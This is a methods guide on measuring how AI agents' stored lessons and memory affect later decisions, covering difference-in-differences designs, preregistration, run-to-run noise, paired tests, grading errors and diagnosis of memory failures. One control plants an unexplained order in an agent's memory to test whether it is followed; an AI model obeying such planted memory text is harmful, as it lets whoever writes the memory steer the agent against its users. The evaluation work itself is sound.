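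Each answer must contain one of the two tool names and a one-sentence reason, so a script can score it without a judge model. The table gives the share of answers that named the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one. Each figure is an average over 11 models and about 2,800 answers.

| Memory item | Purpose | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching lesson, written from a run with the same outcome | The effect under test | 11.6% | 0.1% |
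| Swapped lesson, written from a run with the other outcome | Controls for having any lesson about this job | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Placebo memory, a true but irrelevant fact | Controls for having any memory item | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Planted memory, an order to use the worse tool, with no reason | Checks whether the test can detect an effect | 17.6% | 15.0% |

### The difference-in-differences

A reported failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore measured how much the failure changed the choice with the matching lesson in memory, and subtracted how much it changed the choice with the placebo. This is a difference-in-differences, which statisticians also call an interaction:

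effect = (W[failure, lesson] − W[success, lesson]) − (W[failure, placebo] − W[success, placebo])

W is the share of answers that name the worse tool. With the rates in the table, the effect is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.5 − 0.3 = 11.2 percentage points. The study reports it as +0.112, with a 95 per cent interval of +0.097 to +0.126.

Comparing only the rates after a failure gives the same answer here, 11.6 − 0.4 = 11.2, because the lesson and the placebo had the same rate after a success. The full formula is needed when those rates differ. If the model had chosen the worse tool in 11.3 per cent of cases with the lesson from a success, lessons would be doing harm whatever the outcome, and the effect of chance would be (11.6 − 11.3) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.

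A change in the success column can also make an interaction positive, so Nakayashiki required two further comparisons. After a failure, the matching lesson had to lead to worse choices more often than the placebo did, and more often than the lesson from a success did. Both differences were 11.2 points.

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the same formula for medical trials that test two treatments at once. They also explain that an interaction can appear or vanish depending on whether the researcher subtracts rates or divides them. If a failure raised errors from 10 to 20 per cent with a placebo and from 20 to 40 per cent with a lesson, subtracting would give an interaction of 10 points, but dividing would give none because the rate doubled in both cases. The researcher should choose between subtracting and dividing before seeing the results.

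The analysis uses one number per world. A model scores 1 for naming the worse tool and 0 for naming the better one, and the formula combines its four scores in a world into that number. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* (Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues, 2022) recommends reducing such designs to one difference per unit, because a standard t test can then handle the result. Using a single difference also accounts for the four answers coming from the same world.

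### How a lesson leads to the wrong tool

In one backup job, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that it should try the other tool in the same run whenever the first one fails. This is reasonable advice for finishing a run, but in the next session the model applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the worse tool. It explained that the better one had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back. With the placebo, the same model picked the better tool and cited the success rates.

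The harm might come from lesson writers who draw bad advice from an unlucky failure, or from later sessions that apply sound advice in the wrong place. The study does not measure how common each is. A lesson could do harm without naming the worse tool. None of Grok 4.7's failure lessons named the worse tool, yet Grok chose it in 10.5 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67 per cent of its lessons and never chose it. In one lesson, Claude described a single failure as "expected variance".

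Lessons written from a failure had almost no effect when the session read them after a success, and the worse-tool rate was 0.2 per cent. The harm therefore came from the lesson and the reported failure together. The lesson's advice may have caused it, or the model may have reacted to reading about the failure twice. Nakayashiki suggests separating these explanations with another control, in which the memory item records the failure as a plain fact and gives no advice.

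### When switching tools is clearly a mistake

In half of the worlds, the log includes a statement that there have been no outages and that failures are independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others.

The smaller figure is the better estimate of clear mistakes. When the log does not rule out a current fault, a cautious agent might reasonably avoid a tool that has just failed. Even so, the lesson added no evidence of a fault, and agents given the placebo rarely switched. The comparison uses different worlds, and Nakayashiki registered it as descriptive, so it does not establish how much the added sentence itself reduced the effect.

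### Eleven models and two changed instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. One was a three-sentence note telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. The last four columns give the percentage of answers that named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

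| Model | Effect, points | Standard lesson | Lesson with note | Single instruction | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
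| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 41.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.2 | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 51.0 |

Few of these models are close to the 11.2-point average. Since each model read only its own lessons, we cannot tell whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Claude Opus or follows lessons more readily. Giving each model the other's lessons would help separate these two explanations.

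Kimi K3 never obeyed the order planted in its memory, but its own lessons misled it in one of eight cases. The planted order contradicts the log and gives no reason, so ignoring it is good judgement. A harmless instruction, such as the one to create heron.txt, is therefore a better check of whether a model uses its memory.

None of the memory items measurably changed what the three strongest performers did, but this result also needs caution, because the choice may have been too easy with the log in view. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose harder decisions in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They gave models refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed three similar past cases alongside each request.

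Changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points but had no detectable positive effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. When Yao and colleagues instead removed the recorded decisions and changed the facts of the past cases, those two models' approval rates moved by 19 to 41 points. Past cases that deserved approval made the models less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because it looked weak by comparison. Both models can therefore respond strongly to past cases when the decision is close.

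Both changed instructions helped on average. The note lowered the worse-tool rate from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent, and the single instruction lowered it to 3.1 per cent. Neither measurably helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction made two changes at once, so its advantage could come from treating both outcomes alike or from the option to change nothing. No failure in the study indicated a broken tool. An instruction that makes a model ignore bad luck might also make it ignore a real fault, and a developer should test for that before adopting either change.

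### Lucky successes

Nakayashiki also ran the reverse test, to see whether a lucky success with the worse tool would make the next session use it again. With the matching lesson, the next session used the worse tool in 0.4 per cent of cases after a success and 0.0 per cent after a failure. With the placebo, the rates were 0.3 and 0.1 per cent. The effect is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

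This rules out a large average effect in these worlds, but not all harm. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds when given the lesson from a lucky success, and in none when given the placebo.

The difference between good and bad luck may come from ReasoningBank's instructions, because asking why a run failed presupposes that something was wrong with it. It may also come from the scripts, in which the agent explains its choice of the better tool but not its choice of the worse one. The study tests neither explanation.

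### What freezing the protocol adds

A researcher who can easily rerun an experiment can keep adjusting the prompts until an effect appears. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three parts: specifying the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan before seeing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis.

Nakayashiki froze 74 files, including the worlds, prompts and analysis code, and deposited them publicly. A digital fingerprint of the files was recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain before the main run, and the launch program could not call any model until it had checked the deposit and the fingerprint. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* explains that such a timestamp proves that data existed before a certain time. The timestamp does not rule out earlier attempts at the experiment.

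One answer from Claude Haiku 5.5 named the worse tool but gave a reason that favoured the better one. If Nakayashiki had scored it by its reason, Haiku's small effect would have passed a statistical test that it narrowly failed. The registered rule was to count the named tool, so Nakayashiki kept the original verdict and disclosed the problem.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that preregistration protects less when the subject is a language model, because a researcher can run the model as often as they like before registering. Nakayashiki made five development runs and reports how they shaped the design. The main run used new worlds, which gives some protection against a design tuned to particular tasks.

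Thomas and colleagues propose running the final test on the first suitable model released after registration. They tried this with seven combinations of prompts and settings that had produced false findings on an earlier model, and six did not produce them on the new one. For memory experiments, however, a failure to repeat the result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the true effect could be 35 points in one model and zero in the next.

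### What the study leaves out

The experiment put every lesson directly into the context, so the 11.2 points do not account for lessons that retrieval would miss. Each session also had only one memory item, whereas an agent with dozens of lessons might have others that support the better tool, or several that repeat the same bad advice.

The study did not run any tools, whereas a real agent might start with the worse tool, see it fail and recover. A real agent might also lack a reliable log, and the study did not test whether that would make a misleading lesson more harmful.

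The study does not estimate how often real agents face such choices either. In these worlds, the better tool fails in 7 to 20 per cent of runs. If each failure made agents 11.2 percentage points more likely to choose the worse tool in the next run only, lessons would lead them to choose it in about 1 to 2 per cent of all runs. That would matter little for sending invoices, but could matter for a job where failures are expensive.

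### A template for other agents and lessons

The example column adapts the design to the earlier lesson about running a setup script before the tests.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One choice that a log can record | Whether the agent runs the setup script before the first test |
| Earlier run | One script with two endings | The agent skips setup, and the tests fail or pass |
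| Lessons | The text that the agent's own memory system writes from each ending | Saved word for word |
| Shared evidence | What the next session sees in every condition | The project's instructions and the previous result |
| Memory items | Matching lesson, swapped lesson, plain fact, placebo, planted memory | The plain fact is "The last session skipped setup and the tests failed" |
| Score | The rate of the action under each memory item | The share of runs that skip setup |

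The effect is then

(skip[failed, lesson] − skip[passed, lesson]) − (skip[failed, placebo] − skip[passed, placebo])

A useful lesson should make this value negative. If the agent would not normally see the previous result, the experiment should leave that result out of the shared evidence and compare the lesson with a plain statement of the result, to measure what the advice adds to the fact.

A test for improvement needs tasks on which the agent often errs, whereas a test for harm can start from an error rate near zero, as Nakayashiki's did. Yao and colleagues looked for requests with approval rates between 25 and 75 per cent. They selected 65 based on four decisions each, but only 24 stayed in that range over 34 further decisions, so it helps to check the starting rate with more than a handful of runs.

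Before the main run, the experimenter saves the prompts, tasks, model version, scoring script and formula with a public timestamp. Thomas and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what counts as an invalid answer and how to handle one. The main run uses no tasks from the pilot.

If the lesson passes, the same comparison can show how far it generalizes. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested candidate lessons on four groups of tasks: the original task, similar tasks where the lesson should help, boundary cases that look similar but where the lesson should not apply, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped on the similar tasks but did harm on the boundary cases, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm.

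## Telling a memory effect from chance

An agent's score changes from run to run even without memory, because language models choose their words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents in 12 configurations, ten times each, on the same 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If an agent scores three points higher with memory in a single run, the memory may therefore have had no effect.

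A temperature of zero should make a model always choose the most likely next token, but it did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

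### How memory adds to the noise

In a task stream, memory can carry good or bad luck on one task into many later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebArena's map tasks. When the map website failed to load properly, the agent sometimes estimated a driving distance from coordinates, using the haversine formula for distances on a sphere. Some of these estimates earned credit, and the agent saved the method as advice. Chance seemed to determine when this first happened, and the earlier the agent saved the advice, the more often it was retrieved in later tasks.

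The study ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, VisualWebArena (which adds tasks that depend on images) and SCUBA (tasks in customer-management software). The standard deviation across runs was larger with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

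Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the increase did not appear with every model. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven of 12 further comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Hippo*, ReasoningBank's scores varied more than the no-memory scores on all five websites with GPT-5.6 Sol, but less on all five with Gemini 3 Flash. An experimenter therefore has to measure the spread for the agent under test.

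### What happened when the tasks came in a different order

Earlier studies ran these benchmarks in their numbered order, which tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three examples that Ye, Li and colleagues plot, the agent's success rate without memory started at around 75 per cent and later fell below 40. An agent that meets easy tasks first may build its memory mostly from successes. To find out whether the order mattered, the researchers shuffled the tasks twice and ran each new order three times. The table gives the change in success rate relative to no memory, in percentage points:

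| Task order | WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| First shuffle | −5.7 | −5.0 | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| Second shuffle | −5.0 | −4.1 | −2.0 | +1.5 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default task order but lost an average of about 4.5 in shuffled orders. Repeating the default order any number of times would not have revealed this loss. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders.

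Bad advice explains part of the loss. The agent could only use a browser, but its notes often contained advice to use programming interfaces. Giving the memory-writing model more information about the websites and the grading recovered 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second, but ReasoningBank still scored below the no-memory agent. The study reports no-memory runs only in the default order. Shuffling might lower the no-memory score too if an agent's changes to a website can affect later tasks. Ruling that out would require a no-memory run in a shuffled order.

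Even the gain in the default order could be due to chance. A test on three runs gave a p-value of 0.23, meaning a useless memory would produce a difference at least this large about 23 per cent of the time. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07.

### Re-evaluating a system that has not changed

A direct way to measure noise is to evaluate the same system twice and count the results that differ. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*. They studied automated loops in which a model repeatedly revises a memory system's settings, prompts or code and keeps the revisions that raise the score. The tests were recall questions, including those from LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

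The researchers re-evaluated three starting versions of one of these systems, MemPro, on a total of 462 questions. On the second evaluation, 39 of the 117 wrong answers became right and 22 of the 345 right answers became wrong. The score rose by 3.7 points although nobody had edited anything. A developer who had made a useless edit between the two evaluations would have seen 39 apparent repairs.

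On LoCoMo, about 3 per cent of outcomes flipped between evaluations in the loops that scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer, and about 10 per cent flipped in the loops that used a judge model. Depending on the loop, between 50 and 96 per cent of the accepted revisions changed the score by less than two standard deviations of this noise. Some of those revisions may have helped, but one evaluation of each version was not enough to tell.

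Fang and colleagues then repeated one stage at a time on a MemPro starting version. Grading the same answers again flipped 0.4 per cent of outcomes, generating new answers from the same memory flipped 7.5 per cent, and rebuilding the memory before answering flipped 7.8 per cent. Rebuilding mattered far more in another system, EvolveMem, where it flipped 17 per cent of outcomes, compared with 3.5 per cent for answering again from the same memory. An experiment on a single frozen copy of EvolveMem's memory would miss most of that variation.

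The flip rate also gives a rough minimum for the number of tasks. Fang and colleagues derive this rule for comparing one evaluation of each version:

N ≥ 4ρ / Δ²

An experiment needs at least N = 4ρ/Δ² tasks, where ρ is the share of outcomes that flip with no edit and Δ is the change in success rate the experimenter wants to detect. If 10 per cent of outcomes flip, detecting a five-percentage-point change takes at least 4 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 160 tasks, and detecting a two-point change takes 1,000. At this minimum, the change equals two standard deviations of the noise, so an experiment would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about twice as many tasks.

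### The selection trap

Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task. It attempts 200 tasks and fails 100. A developer writes a lesson for each failure and reruns only those 100 tasks. Even if the lessons have no effect, about 50 of the reruns will succeed, raising the total from 100 successes to about 150. The lessons would then appear to have fixed half of the failures, but the total could not have fallen, because the developer did not rerun any of the tasks that had succeeded.

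The remedy is to rerun the same failed tasks without the lessons as well. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed without the lessons and 62 succeed with them, the lessons added only 12 percentage points to the success rate.

Real tasks are less like coin tosses, because some fail almost every time. *Hippo* measured how often repeated attempts succeed without memory updates. On four WebArena websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3 per cent of single attempts and solved 73.6 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 64.3 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would have solved nearly all the tasks. Retrying recovered 15.7 per cent of failures on the forum site and 47.4 per cent on the shop administration site, and averaged 28.8 per cent across the four sites. The share of failures that retrying alone recovers therefore varies between sets of tasks, and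 the only way to know it is to run the retries.

Gains from Reflexion are especially easy to misattribute to memory because the agent gets a reflection and another attempt at the same time. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two on 100 HotPotQA questions with GPT-4o-mini. All conditions shared the same first attempt, which got 36 per cent right. After up to four retries with reflections, the agent had solved 49 per cent. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that the reflections added 13 points, but the agent that retried without reflections reached 50 per cent.

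In six other settings (three models, each tested on two sets of web tasks), Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four and worse in two. Its largest gain was 16 points (95 per cent interval 8 to 25), so a real effect can remain after controlling for retries.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a less certain benefit from memory. The study reran 181 failed attempts to fix Python bugs. A plain retry fixed 54 of them (29.8 per cent), and a retry with a lesson written by the model fixed 67 (37.0 per cent). Retrying alone would therefore be expected to produce most of the repairs that followed a lesson. Four forms of memory raised the repair rate by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points over a plain retry, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons.

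### A paired test on 200 tasks

When an agent attempts the same tasks with and without memory, the experimenter should compare the results task by task. In this invented example, the agent solves 110 of 200 tasks without memory and 122 with it:

| | Succeeds with memory | Fails with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without memory | 92 | 18 |
| Fails without memory | 30 | 60 |

Memory appears to turn 30 failures into passes and 18 passes into failures, a net gain of 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points. The other 152 tasks had the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which condition is better.

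An exact McNemar test looks only at the 48 tasks whose results differ. If memory has no effect, each of them is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 48 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(48, 30) + C(48, 31) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.11

C(48, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 tasks out of 48. If memory had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the result does not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05, though a split of 32 to 16 would.

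The net gain alone would not reveal this. If memory had fixed 12 tasks and broken none, the gain would also have been 6 points, but the p-value would have been 0.0005. For the original example, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

6 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(30 + 18 − 12²/200) / 200 ≈ 6 ± 6.7 points

or from −0.7 to +12.7.

Agents in two conditions can get nearly the same score while solving different tasks. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks in Bai and colleagues' experiment, an agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that a plain retrying agent failed, and failed 13 that the retrying agent solved. A McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.85, so the 15 tasks alone don't prove that reflection works.

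The test assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks built from the same template, or attempts at the same bug, tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Bai and colleagues treated 640 browser tasks as 64 families of ten. Ye, Zhou and colleagues calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole bugs at random, with all their attempts, instead of single attempts.

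### Why a whole stream counts as one result

If the memory grows during the experiment, the tasks in a stream are not independent. Most of the 30 fixes might come from one early note, and treating them as independent would then make the p-value too small. McNemar's test still works if the tasks are independent and the memory is frozen.

Two sources of noise affect the average gain over K streams of n tasks each:

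standard error = √[(σ_stream² + σ_task² / n) / K]

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. σ_stream is the variation in the gain from one stream to another because the agent wrote different notes, and σ_task is the variation in the results of single tasks. In the paired example, σ_task is about 49 percentage points. Suppose σ_stream is 3 points:

| Design | Total tasks | Standard error, points |
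|---|---|---|
| One stream of 200 tasks | 200 | 4.6 |
| One stream of 2,000 tasks | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| Ten streams of 200 tasks | 2,000 | 1.4 |

A single stream cannot bring the standard error below 3 points, however long it is. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) makes a similar point about agents trained in generated mazes and rooms, where variation between training runs, maps and repeated evaluations must each be reduced in a different way.

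### How many streams, and in which orders

The number of streams depends on the spread between them, which a small pilot can estimate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 threshold, a common approximation is

streams per condition ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs without memory was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per condition, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. If memory doubles the standard deviation to 3 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 36 runs per condition, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 6.

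Six streams per condition is a sensible minimum. The simplest test counts only whether each stream gained or lost. If memory has no effect, the chance that five streams all gain or all lose is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06, and for six it is 0.03. So with fewer than six streams, even a unanimous result can't meet the usual 0.05 threshold on this test.

The experimenter should give each stream its own random task order and run it both with and without memory. If the tasks have a natural order, such as the history of a software project, the experimenter should also run that order several times and report the result separately. Ye, Li and colleagues paid about $25 for each no-memory run through WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-5-mini and expected memory to add little to the cost, so six streams in each condition would cost around $300.

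### Errors in grading

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. Fang and colleagues' judge rarely changed its verdict on the same answer, but when a second judge graded the same answers, the measured gain of one MemPro version fell from +2.74 points to −0.15. Running more streams does not remove this kind of error.

If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both conditions, they shrink the measured effect:

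measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of failures passed − share of successes failed)

A judge that passes 10 per cent of failures and fails 10 per cent of successes turns a true gain of 10 points into 8. Error rates that differ between conditions are more dangerous, because they can create a gain where there is none. This can happen if memory makes an agent's answers longer or more confident and the judge is biased towards such answers. The judge's input should not reveal which condition an answer came from, and a person should check a random sample from both conditions as well as the answers on which two judges disagree.

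Automated tests can also mislead. Ye, Zhou and colleagues first counted a bug as fixed if the tests that had exposed it passed. When they ran the full test suites, they found that retries that had seen the previous attempt's test output had broken something else more often than other retries, which reduced the apparent gains from memory.

In a task stream, an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a grading error. One WebArena question asked how much a user had spent in a shop on a certain day. The agent correctly answered $0.00, but the expected answer was "0", so the grader marked it wrong. The agent then saved advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

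### Reporting a null result

"Memory had no significant effect" can mean that the effect was close to zero or that the experiment was too small to detect a real effect. A confidence interval distinguishes the two. Suppose six streams give gains of +4, −1, +3, +5, 0 and +1 points. The average gain is 2 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval based on the six values runs from −0.5 to +4.5. The experimenter can then report that the data are compatible with any effect in that range.

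The experimenter should choose beforehand the smallest gain that would make the memory worth using. If that gain is 5 points, the interval is evidence against using the memory, but if it is 2 points, the experiment is inconclusive.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of memory and found that retries with a written lesson succeeded 1.7 points less often than retries with the transcript it summarised, with an interval from −8.7 to +4.9. The lesson might still be slightly better, but the data don't justify the extra model call needed to write it. For some comparisons in a follow-up experiment, they decided in advance to call two conditions equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 10 points of zero.

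### A minimal reporting list

A report on a memory experiment should include:

- the model version and settings, and exactly what the comparison runs received;
- whether the memory was frozen or growing, and the number of streams, tasks per stream and task orders;
- the score of every stream, including crashed or excluded runs;
- the average effect with a 95 per cent interval, and whether the interval treats tasks, groups of tasks or streams as independent;
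- the number of tasks that memory fixed and the number it broke, with results for each task (in one comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300);
- the share of outcomes that flip when the same system runs twice with no change;
- the success rate of plain retries, if the experiment reran only failures;
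- the grading method, and how often a second judge or a person disagreed with it;
- every comparison the experimenter made, with a note of which ones were planned in advance;
- the cost of each condition, including the cost of writing and retrieving memories.

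## Finding which stage fails and which memory matters

A lesson can fail to change behaviour at any of the four stages: writing, keeping, retrieval or use. The score looks the same in every case, but each failure needs a different fix. For example, a better search tool won't help an agent that never wrote the lesson down.

Before looking for a fault, the experimenter should confirm that the planted memory changed behaviour and that the no-memory runs left room for improvement.

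### Four checks, in order

| Check | How to make it | What to repair if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was written correctly | Read the store right after the session that should have produced it | What the agent records, and when |
| It survives | Read the store again just before the test task | How the system merges, shortens or deletes entries |
| It reaches the context | Search the exact text that the model received | Retrieval or delivery |
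| The agent acts on it | Put the correct lesson in the context by hand (oracle memory) and count the action | The wording or timing of the lesson, or the model |

Reading the store and the logs takes almost no effort, but finding the right words there does not rule out a failure. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) followed one wrong answer through seven memory systems. The user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, while Alex's app worked with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, the researchers asked which bank the user's app worked with. With six of the seven systems, the model answered StarlingBank.

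Mem0's store contained both bank names, but no entry linked ZephyrBank to the user's app, and the entry about StarlingBank began with "It" and no longer showed whose app it described. A word search for ZephyrBank would have found an entry, wrongly suggesting that the writing stage had worked. In another system, a plain search over the raw conversation returned both banks but missed the message that identified the other app as Alex's. The fault there was in retrieval, even though the right answer reached the model.

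### Replacing one stage at a time

To confirm a suspected fault, the experimenter replaces a stage with a perfect version and sees whether the score recovers. Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| As deployed | Whatever the memory system supplies |
| Perfect retrieval | The relevant items from the system's own store |
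| Perfect evidence | The relevant passages from the original conversations |

The gaps between the conditions measure the errors at each stage:

retrieval error = perfect retrieval − as deployed

writing error = perfect evidence − perfect retrieval

use error = 100% − perfect evidence

The writing error includes information that the system stored and later lost, so distinguishing this from information it never stored still requires reading the store just after writing and again later.

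The same method works for actions, with the rate of the action as the score and a correct lesson written by the experimenter as the perfect evidence. Suppose an agent runs a setup script in 60 per cent of runs without memory, 70 per cent with the deployed memory, 72 per cent with perfect retrieval and 90 per cent with the handwritten lesson. The deployed memory adds 10 points. Perfect retrieval would add only 2 more, while a better-written lesson would add another 18, so the developer should work on how the agent writes lessons. The remaining 10 points are runs where the agent failed to use the lesson or went wrong for some other reason.

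In both perfect conditions, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent similar but wrong items along with the right ones, without marking which were right. This matters for testing corrections, because an agent given only the new instruction never has to choose between it and the old one.

The researchers treat the results as evidence of which stage probably failed, not as an exact breakdown of errors by stage. Poor retrieval, for example, can hide a model's failure to use memory correctly, because the model cannot misuse an item it never receives. The system that searches the raw conversation serves as a control. It loses nothing when it writes, so a writing error measured there would reveal a fault in the test.

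### Lessons that disappear from the store

Checking the memory store only once can miss information that is lost later. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand in session 4 and never raised it again. GPT-6 Luna kept a summary with a word limit and rewrote it after every session. By session 30, the line about the brand had moved from 40 per cent of the way through the summary to 93 per cent. The next few rewrites ran over the limit, so the system cut text from the end, and by session 35 the summary no longer mentioned the brand.

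GPT-4o-mini kept a list of notes on the same conversations, but it recorded the brand as a store, so when the researchers asked about cosmetics in session 12, it named a neighbour's favourite brand instead. After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five.

Changing the model that maintains a memory can also cause losses. In one set of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained a summary for 30 sessions, then Claude Haiku 5.5 took over. By session 50, the share of early facts still in memory was 64 percentage points lower than in matching runs without the change. Systems that store items separately and search them lost almost nothing when the model changed. A developer whose agent rewrites its own summary should repeat the survival check after every model upgrade.

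### Stored but not retrieved

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, measured storage and retrieval separately. They simulated ten phones with more than a year of messages, orders, notes and other records, then gave agents 513 tasks to do on them. Some tasks depended on old records that were no longer on the phone but might still be in the agent's memory.

On those tasks, the memory system MemOS stored 98 per cent of the older records the agent needed, but Qwen3.8-Max retrieved only 18 per cent of them. Six of the eight memory systems stored more than 90 per cent. Even with the strongest systems, the agents retrieved only about half of what they needed.

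With a plain search system, the better agents, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched their memory in 98 to 99 per cent of the tasks that required older records. The difficulty was finding every record, since many tasks depended on several. Qwen3.8-Max succeeded in 69.6 per cent of these tasks when they required one to seven records, but only 19.6 per cent when they required 12 or more. When the researchers gave it all the records, this gap narrowed from 50 percentage points to 13.6. The age of the records made little difference.

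The effect of handing over the records, across all 513 tasks, depended on the agent:

| Agent | Success with plain memory search, % | Success with the records handed over, % |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 5.8 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.3 | 79.3 |

Better retrieval would help all three, but UI-Venus would still fail most tasks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to carry out tasks on the phone. An oracle test scored by task success cannot distinguish a failure to carry out the task from a failure to use the memory, which is another reason to score the specific action the memory should change.

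A search can also fail because the request doesn't indicate what to look for. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents the InMind benchmark, which is built around such requests. In one of its 125 tasks, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the word "macaron" does not resemble "tree-nut allergy", so a search that compares the texts has little to match. The model could make the connection, but only after the search has determined which memories it sees.

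The benchmark separates three explanations for a wrong answer. A direct question tests whether the system stored the fact. Placing the fact in the context tests whether the model knows enough to apply it. When the request only implies the fact, a judge model checks whether the retrieved text contained the fact.

The six memory systems answered up to 100 per cent of the direct questions, but none applied the relevant fact in more than 14.4 per cent of the indirect requests. The same model, GPT-5-mini, applied it in 84 per cent when the fact was in its context. The systems retrieved the right fact for at most 12 per cent of the indirect requests, so they failed mainly at retrieval.

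Even the low application scores overstate memory's contribution. With one plain search method, the model retrieved the right fact in 0.8 per cent of tasks but gave an acceptable answer in 9.6 per cent. Some answers evidently passed without the memory, perhaps because the model gave a general allergy warning. Running the tasks with no memory would measure how often this happens.

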